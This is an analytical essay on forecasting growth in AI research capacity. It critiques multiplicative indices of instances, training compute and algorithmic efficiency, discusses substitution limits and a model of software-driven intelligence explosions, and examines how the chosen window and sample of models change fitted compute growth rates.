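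Multiplying the threshold count by the size of training runs is misleading because the count rises mainly as training runs get larger, so the product counts that growth twice. At the same scenario's rates, training compute alone would grow by 2.0 × 4.6 = 9.2× a year, nearly twice the 5.1× a year growth in compute actually used by models near the frontier (own arithmetic).

Multiplying the number of instances by the training compute per model gives a count of copies weighted by training compute, not a number of systems or an amount of computing. This index is the same for ten million copies of a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP as for one million copies of a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who uses it therefore assumes that ten copies of one model count as much as one copy of a model trained on ten times the compute. Whether this is reasonable depends on how far many weaker systems can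 replace one stronger system.

### Counting the same gain twice

The general formula *N* × *C* × *A*, given at the start, can count better training twice. Better training lowers *c*, the compute a copy needs at a given level of ability, and so raises *N*. If the forecaster then multiplies by *C* and *A*, they count the same improvement both as more copies and as better ones.

In the earlier example, a company could use better training to run more copies or to improve each copy, but not both in full. Without rounding, its inference compute grows 2.5× in a year and its effective training compute 13.5×. If it can exchange the second gain one for one between cheaper copies and better ones, its choices include (own arithmetic):

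- 34 times as many copies of equal ability
- 2.5 times as many copies, each with 13.5 times the effective training compute
- with the gain split evenly on a log scale, 9.2 times as many copies, each with 3.7 times the effective training compute

The product is 34× in every case. A forecaster can get more only by multiplying the 34× from the first choice by the 13.5× from the second, which gives 456×. The formula works only if *N* is the number of copies with compute per copy held constant, so that *N* grows with the hardware alone.

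*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this mistake by counting each growth factor once. Its ten-year projection without a software feedback loop multiplies growth of 10,000× in training compute, 1,000× in algorithmic efficiency and 10,000× in inference compute to get 10¹¹. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that 25× is too low because smarter copies may be worth more. This means that trading more copies for smarter ones is better than a one-for-one exchange, and they may be right.

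Combining numbers from different sources can reintroduce the problem in a less obvious way. For example, replacing the 2.5× for inference compute with Li's 4.6× would give an AI population growing 46× a year, but it would also increase the overlap already noted between falling prices and growing hardware, since chips with better memory also make tokens cheaper.

Training and inference also draw on the same supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing among research, training and inference, because that division is seldom public. Suppose a developer that uses 20% of its chips for inference and the rest for training raises the inference share to 40%. Its instances double, its training compute falls by a quarter, and *N* × *C* rises by half with no new hardware (own arithmetic). The developer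 can't repeat this for many years, because the share can't go above 100%. If it instead doubled its chips and kept the original split, both factors would double and the product would quadruple.

### Comparing AI systems with human researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the 25× with the supply of human researchers, which they say grows by at most 4% a year, and describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster. They get this ratio, like their figure of 500, by dividing percentage growth rates. Dividing the log growth rates instead gives 82 (own arithmetic). There is a separate dispute about whether the 25× and the 4% measure the same kind of thing.

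Critics object that the AI side includes every improvement in computing and software, while the human side is close to a head count. Human researchers also get faster computers and better software each year, and they will increasingly have AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to make progress by reanalysing existing data and running simulations, but both methods would help human researchers too. They define human research effort as the number of researchers multiplied by average productivity, but the 4% figure leaves out what better tools add to productivity.

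Defenders of the comparison reply that a company with twice the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers almost at once, whereas a new human researcher takes decades to raise and train. AI systems can also work much faster than people, and guesses in this debate range from 50 to 1,000 times as fast. And it isn't obvious that a shortage of computing holds most human researchers back.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's definitions also contain a partial answer. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution without frontier AI. If a chemist does twice as much work with an AI assistant, the extra work counts as AI research effort. This covers AI tools, but not ordinary computers, instruments and software.

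The objection changes the ratio a lot, but the AI side still grows faster. Suppose better tools doubled the productivity of every human researcher every year, which is far more than anyone has observed. Human research effort would grow 2.08× a year, and the ratio of log growth rates would fall from 82 to 4.4. Another way to treat both sides alike is to leave out all efficiency gains and compare only headcounts. The number of AI instances then grows 2.5× a year with the hardware, and the number of researchers grows 1.04×, which gives a ratio of 23 (own arithmetic). Getting a multiple of several hundred requires both adjusting only the AI side for efficiency and dividing percentage growth rates instead of log growth rates.

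## When multiplying the factors is justified

Multiplying the factors assumes that doubling any one of them doubles the result, however large or small the others are. This holds only if:

- each factor has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so that "twice as much" means something
- the proportional effect of one factor doesn't depend on the level of the others
- each factor has an exponent of one, so that doubling it doubles the result instead of, say, raising it by 40%
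- no gain enters through two factors at once
- no factor becomes a bottleneck that makes growth in the others useless.

Better training can raise both the number of instances and their quality, so multiplying the two can count the same improvement twice, as described earlier. The other conditions need separate tests.

### Ratios that mean something

The number of instances and training compute can be multiplied as factors because both are measured on ratio scales. Zero instances do no work, and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twice 10²⁶ FLOP in any unit. Algorithmic efficiency can be multiplied too, because it is defined as a ratio of two amounts of compute.

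Most measures of capability don't meet the conditions for multiplying. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 160 to 174 is growth of 9%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the order of the models and the gaps between them would stay the same, but the rise would be from 60 to 74, or 23% (own arithmetic). If such a score is multiplied by a number of instances, the growth rate of the product therefore depends on where the designers put zero. The share of tasks that AI can do has a true zero, but it can't go above 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Tadepalli avoids this by tracking the share that AI *can't* do, which can keep halving.

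Another way is to convert capability into something countable. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a new capability as one "doubling" of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This gives capability meaningful ratios in principle, but nobody has a good way to measure them. For example, it is hard to say how many doublings OpenAI gained by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation to make ChatGPT. The conversion also assumes that every new ability is worth some number of extra copies of the old model.

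### Exponents other than one

A more general index gives each factor its own exponent:

*I* = *N*^*a* × *C*^*b* × *A*^*c*

*g*(*I*) = *a* *g*(*N*) + *b* *g*(*C*) + *c* *g*(*A*)

The plain product is the special case in which *a*, *b* and *c* all equal one. An exponent of ½ takes the square root of a factor's growth multiple, which halves its contribution to the log growth rate. If instances grow 2.5× a year, training compute 4.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×, the plain product grows 34× a year. It grows 21× if only *a* is ½, and 9× if only *b* and *c* are ½ (own arithmetic).

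*C* and *A* should have the same exponent, since doubling algorithmic efficiency is supposed to have the same effect as doubling compute. That is true only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which some experiments contradict.

The footnote on language models in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, described earlier, is an example of an exponent below one. It implies that doubling running efficiency takes a fourfold gain in effective training compute, so the exponent is ½. The AI population then grows about 8× a year instead of 25×, and after ten years the populations at these two rates differ by a factor of about 100,000 (own arithmetic).

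The board-game result in the same footnote has an exponent of about 1.2, which would give 38× a year (own arithmetic). The main text uses an exponent of one, which lies between ½ and 1.2, but of those two, only the ½ comes from language models.

### Testing the exponent against prices

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the 10× partly with theory, but their main evidence is the 500-fold fall in the price of achieving a given MMLU score. If running costs fell as fast as the price did, the square root must be wrong.

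The sizes of the two models in that comparison provide a check. The older one, a version of GPT-3.5, had 175 billion parameters and scored 64.8. The newer one, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion and scored 73.0. The compute needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the newer model needs about 22 times less. The remaining factor of 23 in the price came from other sources, such as cheaper hardware, thinner margins and software that keeps chips busier. Only the last of these is a gain in running efficiency. A 22× reduction over the 2.3 years of the price comparison is 3.8× a year. The newer model was already sold at a similar price in September 2024, and counting only up to then gives 5.5× a year (own arithmetic).

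For broader price data, Tadepalli cites raw declines of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. He relies instead on a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which splits the price decline for openly available models into about 1.3× a year from hardware and about 3× from algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the algorithmic part is 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×. That is almost exactly the square root of 10, though the match may be a coincidence, since the study covers a few models over a short period.

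Developers can spend extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, either by training a small model on more data than usual or by training it to imitate a large one. This widens the gap between the raw and adjusted figures, but it belongs in MacAskill and Moorhouse's factor, so 3.2× may be too low for their purpose. The 10× still looks too high, though, and Zhu's more recent data, which show quality-adjusted token prices falling only about 2.1× a year, don't support it. With a running-efficiency gain of 3.2× to 5.5×, the AI population would grow 8× to 14× a year (own arithmetic).

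### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can also go the other way and save on training by letting a smaller model think for longer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, has a formula for this:

capability = *C* × *ι*^(1/*m*)

Here *C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, *ι* (iota) is the inference compute used on a task as a multiple of the normal amount, and *m* is between about 1 and 2. For example, if *m* is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute can do what would otherwise take a training run of 10³¹ FLOP.

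The formula has the form of a product with an exponent, but it holds only over a limited range. Most single techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combinations seldom shift more than a few. Beyond that range, more inference doesn't help with a task that is too hard for the model. The value of extra inference therefore depends on how much training the model has had, which a product doesn't capture.

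Longer thinking can also take a lot of hardware. Forethought warns that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one second. Ten million such systems would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

*GATE* also has a formula for the number of "digital workers" on each task, with no single exponent for training compute. Once the largest training run is big enough for a task, the task needs a fixed minimum of effective compute to run, and a bigger training run doesn't lower it. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates of 2.5× a year for inference hardware and 3× for algorithms, the number of digital workers on such a task grows 7.5× a year. For a task that AI has only just become able to do, each tenfold increase in training cuts the effective compute needed to run it by a factor of 10 to 100. With the numbers in the worked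 example, a newly possible task would reach its minimum in about 11 months, while its digital workers multiplied roughly 600-fold, and their growth would then drop to 7.5× a year (own arithmetic).

The 7.5× figure is probably a little low, because the formula leaves out ways to use extra training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. But a count of copies at fixed ability mostly concerns tasks that AI can already do, and for those tasks the formula gives a rate close to the square-root estimate.

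### Bottlenecks

A product has no bottlenecks, since enough of one factor can make up for a shortage of any other. Economists usually describe inputs with a function that lets them choose how easily one replaces another. For two inputs with equal weights, it is

*Y* = (½ *x*₁^*ρ* + ½ *x*₂^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

where *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution*. When *σ* is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is very large, they are interchangeable.

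Suppose both inputs start at 1, and the first rises to 100 while the second stays at 1. With *σ* = 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and output is 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1) = 1.98. Even an infinite amount of the first input would raise output only to 2. The table gives the result for other elasticities (own arithmetic).

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one of two inputs rises 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
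| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 50.5 |
| Simple product, for comparison | 100 |

Poor substitution between the inputs explains only part of the gap between 100 and 1.98, namely the drop from 10 to 1.98. The drop from 100 to 10 occurs because doubling both inputs doubles output in this function but quadruples it in a simple product.

Nobody knows which row applies to AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from *GATE*, and similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how capital and labour substitute in the whole economy. Tadepalli reports that nobody has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for human researchers. The closest study, by Whitfill and Wu in 2025, estimated the substitution between compute for experiments and human research labour. It found an elasticity of 2.58 (easy substitution) when it counted all research compute, but about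 zero (almost no substitution) when it counted experiments at the scale of the largest models.

### First-year students and Alec Radford

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to replace the single number. Earlier models of AI research, including Forethought's, add up all research labour on one scale, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds it just as implausible that many copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

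This argument rests on intuition, not evidence. The intuition is stronger for copies of a model than for students, because a large enough crowd of students would include a few who would become researchers like Radford, while copies of one model mostly share the same limits.

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Capability, the share that AI can do, is written α. Efficiency (work per unit of inference compute) multiplied by the available inference compute gives the supply of AI labour, *X*, which he measures in the same units as the human staff, *L*. The most research that the two can produce together is

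*R* = [α^(1/*σ*) *X*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − α)^(1/*σ*) *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

as long as AI labour is plentiful relative to the share of tasks it can do. Otherwise *R* is simply *L* + *X*. The table applies this with *σ* = 0.61 and gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone (own arithmetic).

| | AI labour equal to human labour | 25 times as much AI labour |
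|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 2.0 | 24 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, growing the AI population 25× raises output 2.5×. Another 25× would add only 18%, and no amount of AI labour could take output past 5.9. Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 90% without adding AI labour doesn't raise output, because the same labour has to cover more tasks. Making this change along with the first 25× increase in population raises output 12×. The proportion by which each change raises output therefore depends on the other, but multiplying the factors assumes that it doesn't.

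### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more hardware or human staff, an outcome he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Sustaining that acceleration is difficult because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The *return* to research is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates if the return is above one and slows if it is below one.

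Forethought uses one return for all software progress and thinks it is probably above one, citing an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4). Tadepalli uses two returns, both of which must be above one. The efficiency return counts doublings of AI labour per unit of compute, and the capability return counts doublings of the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. If only efficiency improves fast enough, those tasks limit research, while if only capability does, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

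He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86. At that return, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before (own arithmetic, using Forethought's formula), so the explosion would be slow at first.

The capability return takes more steps:

- The time horizon of the best models has grown 1.93 log points a year since 2023.
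- About 46% of that growth comes from software, and the rest from more training compute.
- Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This follows from a tail index of 1.31, which describes how much research time goes into long tasks.
- With an elasticity of 0.61, the ceiling on research rises faster than the human-only share shrinks.

Together these give 3.45, well above one. The tail index has the weakest support because it is estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour lowers it to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4 (own arithmetic), which is still above one.

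### What the simulations found

Tadepalli then made 200,000 random draws of all six inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above one in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

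Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the lowest estimate would give an efficiency return of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.36 (own arithmetic).

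The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. Its data also cover different periods. The staff growth data are mostly from late 2022 onward, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Within a single task, the model still allows quantity to substitute for quality, so the objection about Radford applies there too, though less strongly.

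In the model, the slower of the two processes sets the long-run growth of research output. At the baseline values, AI labour per unit of compute grows 2.5× a year and the ceiling grows about 19×. A product index would therefore grow 49× a year, but research output eventually grows only 2.5× a year (own arithmetic).

### What defenders of the product can say

The best-known defence is that a product can be a good approximation for small changes. In the two-input function with an elasticity of 0.5, raising one input by 10% raises output by 4.8%. A product with exponents of ½ gives 4.9%, which is close enough for forecasting. But AI inputs grow much faster than 10% a year. Raising one input 25-fold multiplies output by 1.9 in the two-input function, by 5 in the product with exponents of ½, and by 25 in the simple product (own arithmetic).

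The approximation holds for much longer if the inputs grow together, because none of them becomes a bottleneck. Developers have good reason to keep the inputs in balance by spending on whatever is scarcest. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that their combined rate for training describes marginal gains, and that because the inputs are complementary, one cannot simply extrapolate from growth in a single input over many orders of magnitude. Their ten-year projection without a software feedback loop is fairly consistent with this caveat, because training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow by broadly similar amounts. Their projection with the loop is inconsistent with it, because algorithmic efficiency grows a billionfold while training compute still grows only 10,000×.

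Multiplying the factors can also be defended using Tadepalli's own model. If capability keeps rising quickly, AI eventually does nearly all the research, and output grows at the same rate as the supply of AI labour. That supply is inference compute multiplied by running efficiency, each with an exponent of one, which is the same form as the 25× index. With hardware growing 2.5× a year and efficiency growing at his baseline rate, the supply of AI labour would grow about 6.3× a year (own arithmetic). The 25× index may therefore have the right form for a world in which AI does most of the research, even if its rate is too high.

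## How the chosen period and set of models change a fitted rate

Forecasters using any form of product index have to estimate a growth rate for each factor from dated measurements. They either compare the first and last values or fit a straight line to the logarithms of all the values. The two methods respond differently to errors and to changes in the pace of growth, so they can give different rates for the same data.

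### Two end points

If a quantity grows from *X*(0) to *X*(*T*) over *T* years, its average log growth rate is

*g* = [ln *X*(*T*) − ln *X*(0)] / *T*

The result depends only on the values at the two dates. If the baseline is wrong by a factor *k*, the log growth rate is off by ln *k* / *T*, where *T* is the time between the dates. Overestimating the baseline makes growth look slower, and underestimating it does the reverse. The table shows how a twofold error changes a true rate of 4.5× a year (own arithmetic).

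| Length of window | Error in the log growth rate | Rate if the baseline is twice too high | Rate if the baseline is twice too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2.3× | 9.0× |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 3.2× | 6.4× |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 3.9× | 5.2× |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 4.2× | 4.8× |

Twofold errors in estimates of training compute are common. For example, Aschenbrenner's figure for GPT-2 is about twice MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, that difference changes the annual growth factor by about 20% (own arithmetic).

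*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits of scaling, gives a typical end-point estimate. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips due at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total system speed rises about 160× in four years, or 3.55× a year. If the 2022 figure were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the annual rate would be between 3.0× and 4.2× (own arithmetic).

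Over short periods, even the choice between two correct baselines changes the fitted rate. Epoch AI tracks which AI data centre has the most computing power. On 11 August 2024 it was a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and on 2 September it was Colossus 1 with 100,000. By 23 June 2025 the record was 300,000. The record grew by 4.6× a year if measured from the Google site, but by 3.9× if measured from Colossus 1, three weeks later (own arithmetic). Over the longer period since Colossus 1 opened, the record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year.

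### A line through all the points

The other method is least squares. It finds the straight line that minimises the squared vertical distances to the logarithms of the data. Writing *y* for ln *X* and a bar for an average, the slope is

*g* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Its precision depends strongly on the length of the window. If *n* points spread evenly over *T* years, the sum at the bottom is about *nT*²/12. If the points scatter around the line with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of the slope is therefore *σ*√12 / (*T*√*n*). A longer window also contains more points. With *r* new points a year, *n* = *rT*, and

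standard error = *σ*√(12/*r*) / *T*^1.5

Doubling the period makes the error in the fitted growth rate 2.8 times smaller. Suppose that ten models come out each year, that they typically lie a factor of three above or below the trend, and that the true rate is 5× a year. A fit to two years of data then gives a 90% interval of about 2.5× to 10×, and a fit to eight years gives 4.6× to 5.5×. Comparing only one model from each end of the eight years would give 3.6× to 6.9× (own arithmetic).

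Regression also reduces the effect of a single odd value. If the last of *n* points is too high by a factor *k*, the slope rises by about 6 ln *k* / (*nT*), which is 6/*n* of the error in the end-point method. An odd point's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date. An unusually large model therefore steepens the line if it falls at the end of the window, flattens it if it falls at the start, and hardly changes it if it falls in the middle.

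So far this assumes that the true rate is constant. When it changes, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the rates at different times, and for evenly spread data growth at time *t* gets the weight

*w*(*t*) = 6*t*(*T* − *t*) / *T*³

The fitted line gives no weight to growth at either end of the window and the most weight to growth in the middle. Growth during the middle month raises the whole second half relative to the first, while growth during the final month moves only the last few points and barely changes the slope. The last 30% of the window gets 21.6% of the weight, and the last 10% gets 2.8%. The end-point method weights every year equally.

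Suppose a quantity grows 4× a year for the first 70% of a window and 10× a year for the rest. The two methods give (own arithmetic):

- regression: ln 4 + 0.216 × (ln 10 − ln 4) = 1.584, or 4.9× a year
- end points: ln 4 + 0.3 × (ln 10 − ln 4) = 1.661, or 5.3× a year

Neither is close to the current rate of 10×. With a ten-year window, the fitted line also ends a factor of 3.8 below the actual final value, so a forecast that extends it starts too low and grows too slowly. A longer window reduces the noise in the fitted rate but includes years that may no longer be relevant.

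Real data are rarely spread evenly over time, and databases of AI models contain many more recent models than old ones. Because the weight always peaks at the average date of the data, recent growth usually counts for more than the formula suggests.

### The tenfold trend of 2018

The best-known growth rate for training compute comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez better known as "AI and Compute". It reports the 300,000-fold increase that Hernandez and Brown later used in their index, and describes it as roughly a factor of 10 each year. The doubling time was 3.4 months, which is 11.5× a year. Calculating from the end points gives a similar rate, as 300,000× over the 5.25 years from AlexNet (September 2012) to AlphaZero (December 2017) is 11× a year (own arithmetic).

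Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three. They could check their figure for AlexNet, because counting the operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) and working back from the training time gave 0.0058. They had to guess the figure for the version of Google's translation system in use. It had 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version they could calculate but took one pass through it instead of ten, so they multiplied the calculated figure by √(10 × 100), or about 32. That step alone could be wrong by a factor of three. A threefold error at one end of the window would change the fitted rate from 11× a year to 9× or 14× (own arithmetic).

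The choice of models mattered more. OpenAI picked well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". An appendix lists important results that did not, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than the image classifier VGG had needed in 2014. Measured from AlexNet to the transformer, training compute grew only 1.8× a year (own arithmetic). This is consistent with the 10× rate, because OpenAI wanted to know how large the biggest experiments were getting, but that rate doesn't describe AI research in general.

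It also came from a period that ended at an unusual moment. The last data points were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing enormous numbers of simulated games. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a forum post by Alex Lyzhov, added later models to the chart and found that compute doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Annual growth therefore fell from 10× to less than 1.3× (own arithmetic). By 2021, a model on OpenAI's trend line would have needed around 100 times more compute than GPT-3.

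Lyzhov's window had the opposite problem, because it began with the AlphaGo systems. With Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4, training compute grew 4.5× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4, but only 2.3× a year from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 (own arithmetic).

### Refitting the same years

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used 123 models, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. To see why their result differed from OpenAI's, they refitted their data over OpenAI's period. The table gives 95% intervals and growth factors that we calculated ourselves.

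| Models | Window | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 models | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 31 models | September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 62 models | December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 6.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 93 models | September 2012 – February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 4.3× |
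| Sevilla and colleagues, 16 very large models | September 2015 – 2022 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

A fit to twice as many models over the period OpenAI used gave nearly the same rate as OpenAI's. Extending that period by four years cut the fitted rate by more than half.

In the middle of the table, compute grew 9.5× a year in the first part of the period and 6.3× in the second, yet only 4.3× a year over the whole period. If the same kind of model had grown steadily throughout, the overall rate would lie between the other two. It lies below both because the first fitted line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop. This drop occurs because the mix of models changed, not because training runs shrank 20-fold in December 2017.

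Sevilla and colleagues explain this with a separate group of very large models that appeared in late 2015, when companies started to spend far more on a few flagship projects. Without that group, the doubling times before and after the end of 2017 look similar, at 4.5 and 4.2 months. Separating the group removes only part of the problem, because there is still about a fivefold drop between the two fitted lines (own arithmetic) and the doubling time for the whole period is again 5.7 months. They also chose the members of the group by eye, fitted a numerical threshold afterwards, and say they aren't confident in the distinction.

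Some choices of date matter less. Starting the modern era in 2010 instead of 2012 changed the doubling time only from 5.7 to 5.6 months.

### Epoch AI's analysis of 2024

By May 2024 the database had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper, and Epoch AI fitted the trends again. The results are more than two years old, but they are still the fullest published account of how the rate depends on the chosen period and set of models. All intervals are 90% intervals, and frontier models are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

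| Models | Window | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Notable models | February 2022 – May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5 to 11.8) |
| Notable models | 2010 – June 2020 | 3.2× (2.7 to 3.8) |
| Frontier models | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Frontier models | 2010 – June 2020 | 6.9× (5.9 to 8.0) |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | After 2018 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
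| Frontier models, with both | After 2018 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) |

The first two rows show the effect of window length. The full window is 6.4 times as long as the one from February 2022, so if models were spread evenly over time, its interval should be about 16 times narrower on a log scale. It is about 9 times narrower (own arithmetic) because recent years contain more models. The recent rate of 4.4× is close to the long-run rate, but its interval is wide enough to also be consistent with a collapse in growth or a return to OpenAI's trend.

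Whether growth sped up or slowed down depends on the set of models. Adding the four years after June 2020 raised the rate for notable models from 3.2× to 4.1× and lowered the rate for frontier models from 6.9× to 5.3×. The two changes are consistent because ordinary models were catching up with the largest ones.

Epoch AI checked how well these rates would have predicted later models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year from there gives 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 5× a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. However, the 4× to 5× range came from data that included GPT-4, which weakens the test. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the 3.2× and 6.9× rates, which give 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ (own arithmetic). After less than three years, the first is about 2.5 times too low and the second more than three times too high.

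### Testing for a break in trend

To decide whether a single exponential is enough, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the logarithms of the data. One was a straight line. Another had a bend, so that the growth rate changes at some date, and a third had both a bend and a jump. The last was a hyperbola, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so any fair comparison has to correct for flexibility. Epoch AI used three methods:

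- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is, up to a constant, *n* ln(mean squared error) + *p* ln *n*, where *p* is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better, and each extra parameter has to reduce the error enough to pay for itself.
- Cross-validation fits the curve to nine tenths of the data, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has had its turn.
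- The bootstrap repeats the whole comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data and counts how often each curve wins.

For notable models, adding a bend to the fitted line made the BIC worse by 6 points and left the cross-validation error unchanged at 3.27. The bent line did better than the straight line in 42% of resamples. This isn't evidence of steady growth, because notable models include small academic systems as well as giant ones, and they scatter so widely around the line that a real change of pace could go unnoticed. The bent line gave a recent rate of 5.6× a year, with a 90% interval from 3.9× to more than 100,000×. Upper limits this high arise when a resample puts the bend near the end of the data, leaving only a handful of models after it.

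Frontier models scatter much less, with a cross-validation error of 0.53 when the two AlphaGo systems are left out. For these models, adding the bend improved the BIC by 21 points, which statisticians would normally call very strong evidence, and it gave a better fit in every resample. Epoch AI had searched for the best date for the bend, and a standard significance test exaggerates the evidence in such cases because it assumes the date was fixed in advance. But under that test, the probability of such an improvement by chance alone was about one in seven million, so correcting for the search would hardly matter. The case for a slowdown is therefore good, although the bend reduced the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

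The size of the slowdown is much less certain. It depends on whether the AlphaGo systems count and whether the curve may jump:

| Frontier models, growth per year after the break | Bend only | Bend and jump |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero left out | 4.2× | 4.8× |
| Both included | 3.3× | 4.4× |

A bent line is continuous, so two very large systems near the bend pull it upwards, making the fitted growth faster before them and slower after them. If the fit allows a jump, the line can drop back to the level of ordinary frontier models, and the later growth looks faster. Leaving the two systems out is reasonable for anyone forecasting language models, since most of the compute for those two systems went into simulating games. But statistical tests can't determine which models are relevant to a forecast, so excluding them is a judgement.

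Epoch AI suggests that growth was faster before 2018 because experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. If it is right, the fast growth before 2018 was a one-off, and the 5.3× rate for the whole period is too high a starting point for forecasts. If the data were evenly spread, rates of 4.2× after 2018 and 5.3× overall would imply about 6.3× before 2018 (own arithmetic).

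### Which models get into the sample

The 9.5× a year rate for language models clearly reflects the choice of models. In 2017 language models were far smaller than the largest game-playing and image systems. Over the next three years developers scaled them up until they were the largest models of all, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier. Epoch AI's bent-line fit to the ten largest language models gives a slowdown to 5.0× a year around the middle of 2020, near the release of GPT-3. Extending the 9.5× rate beyond 2020 would have projected catch-up growth that had already ended. Fitting only OpenAI's five main GPT models gives 10.9× a year, with a wide interval of 4.0× to 62.6× because the sample is so small.

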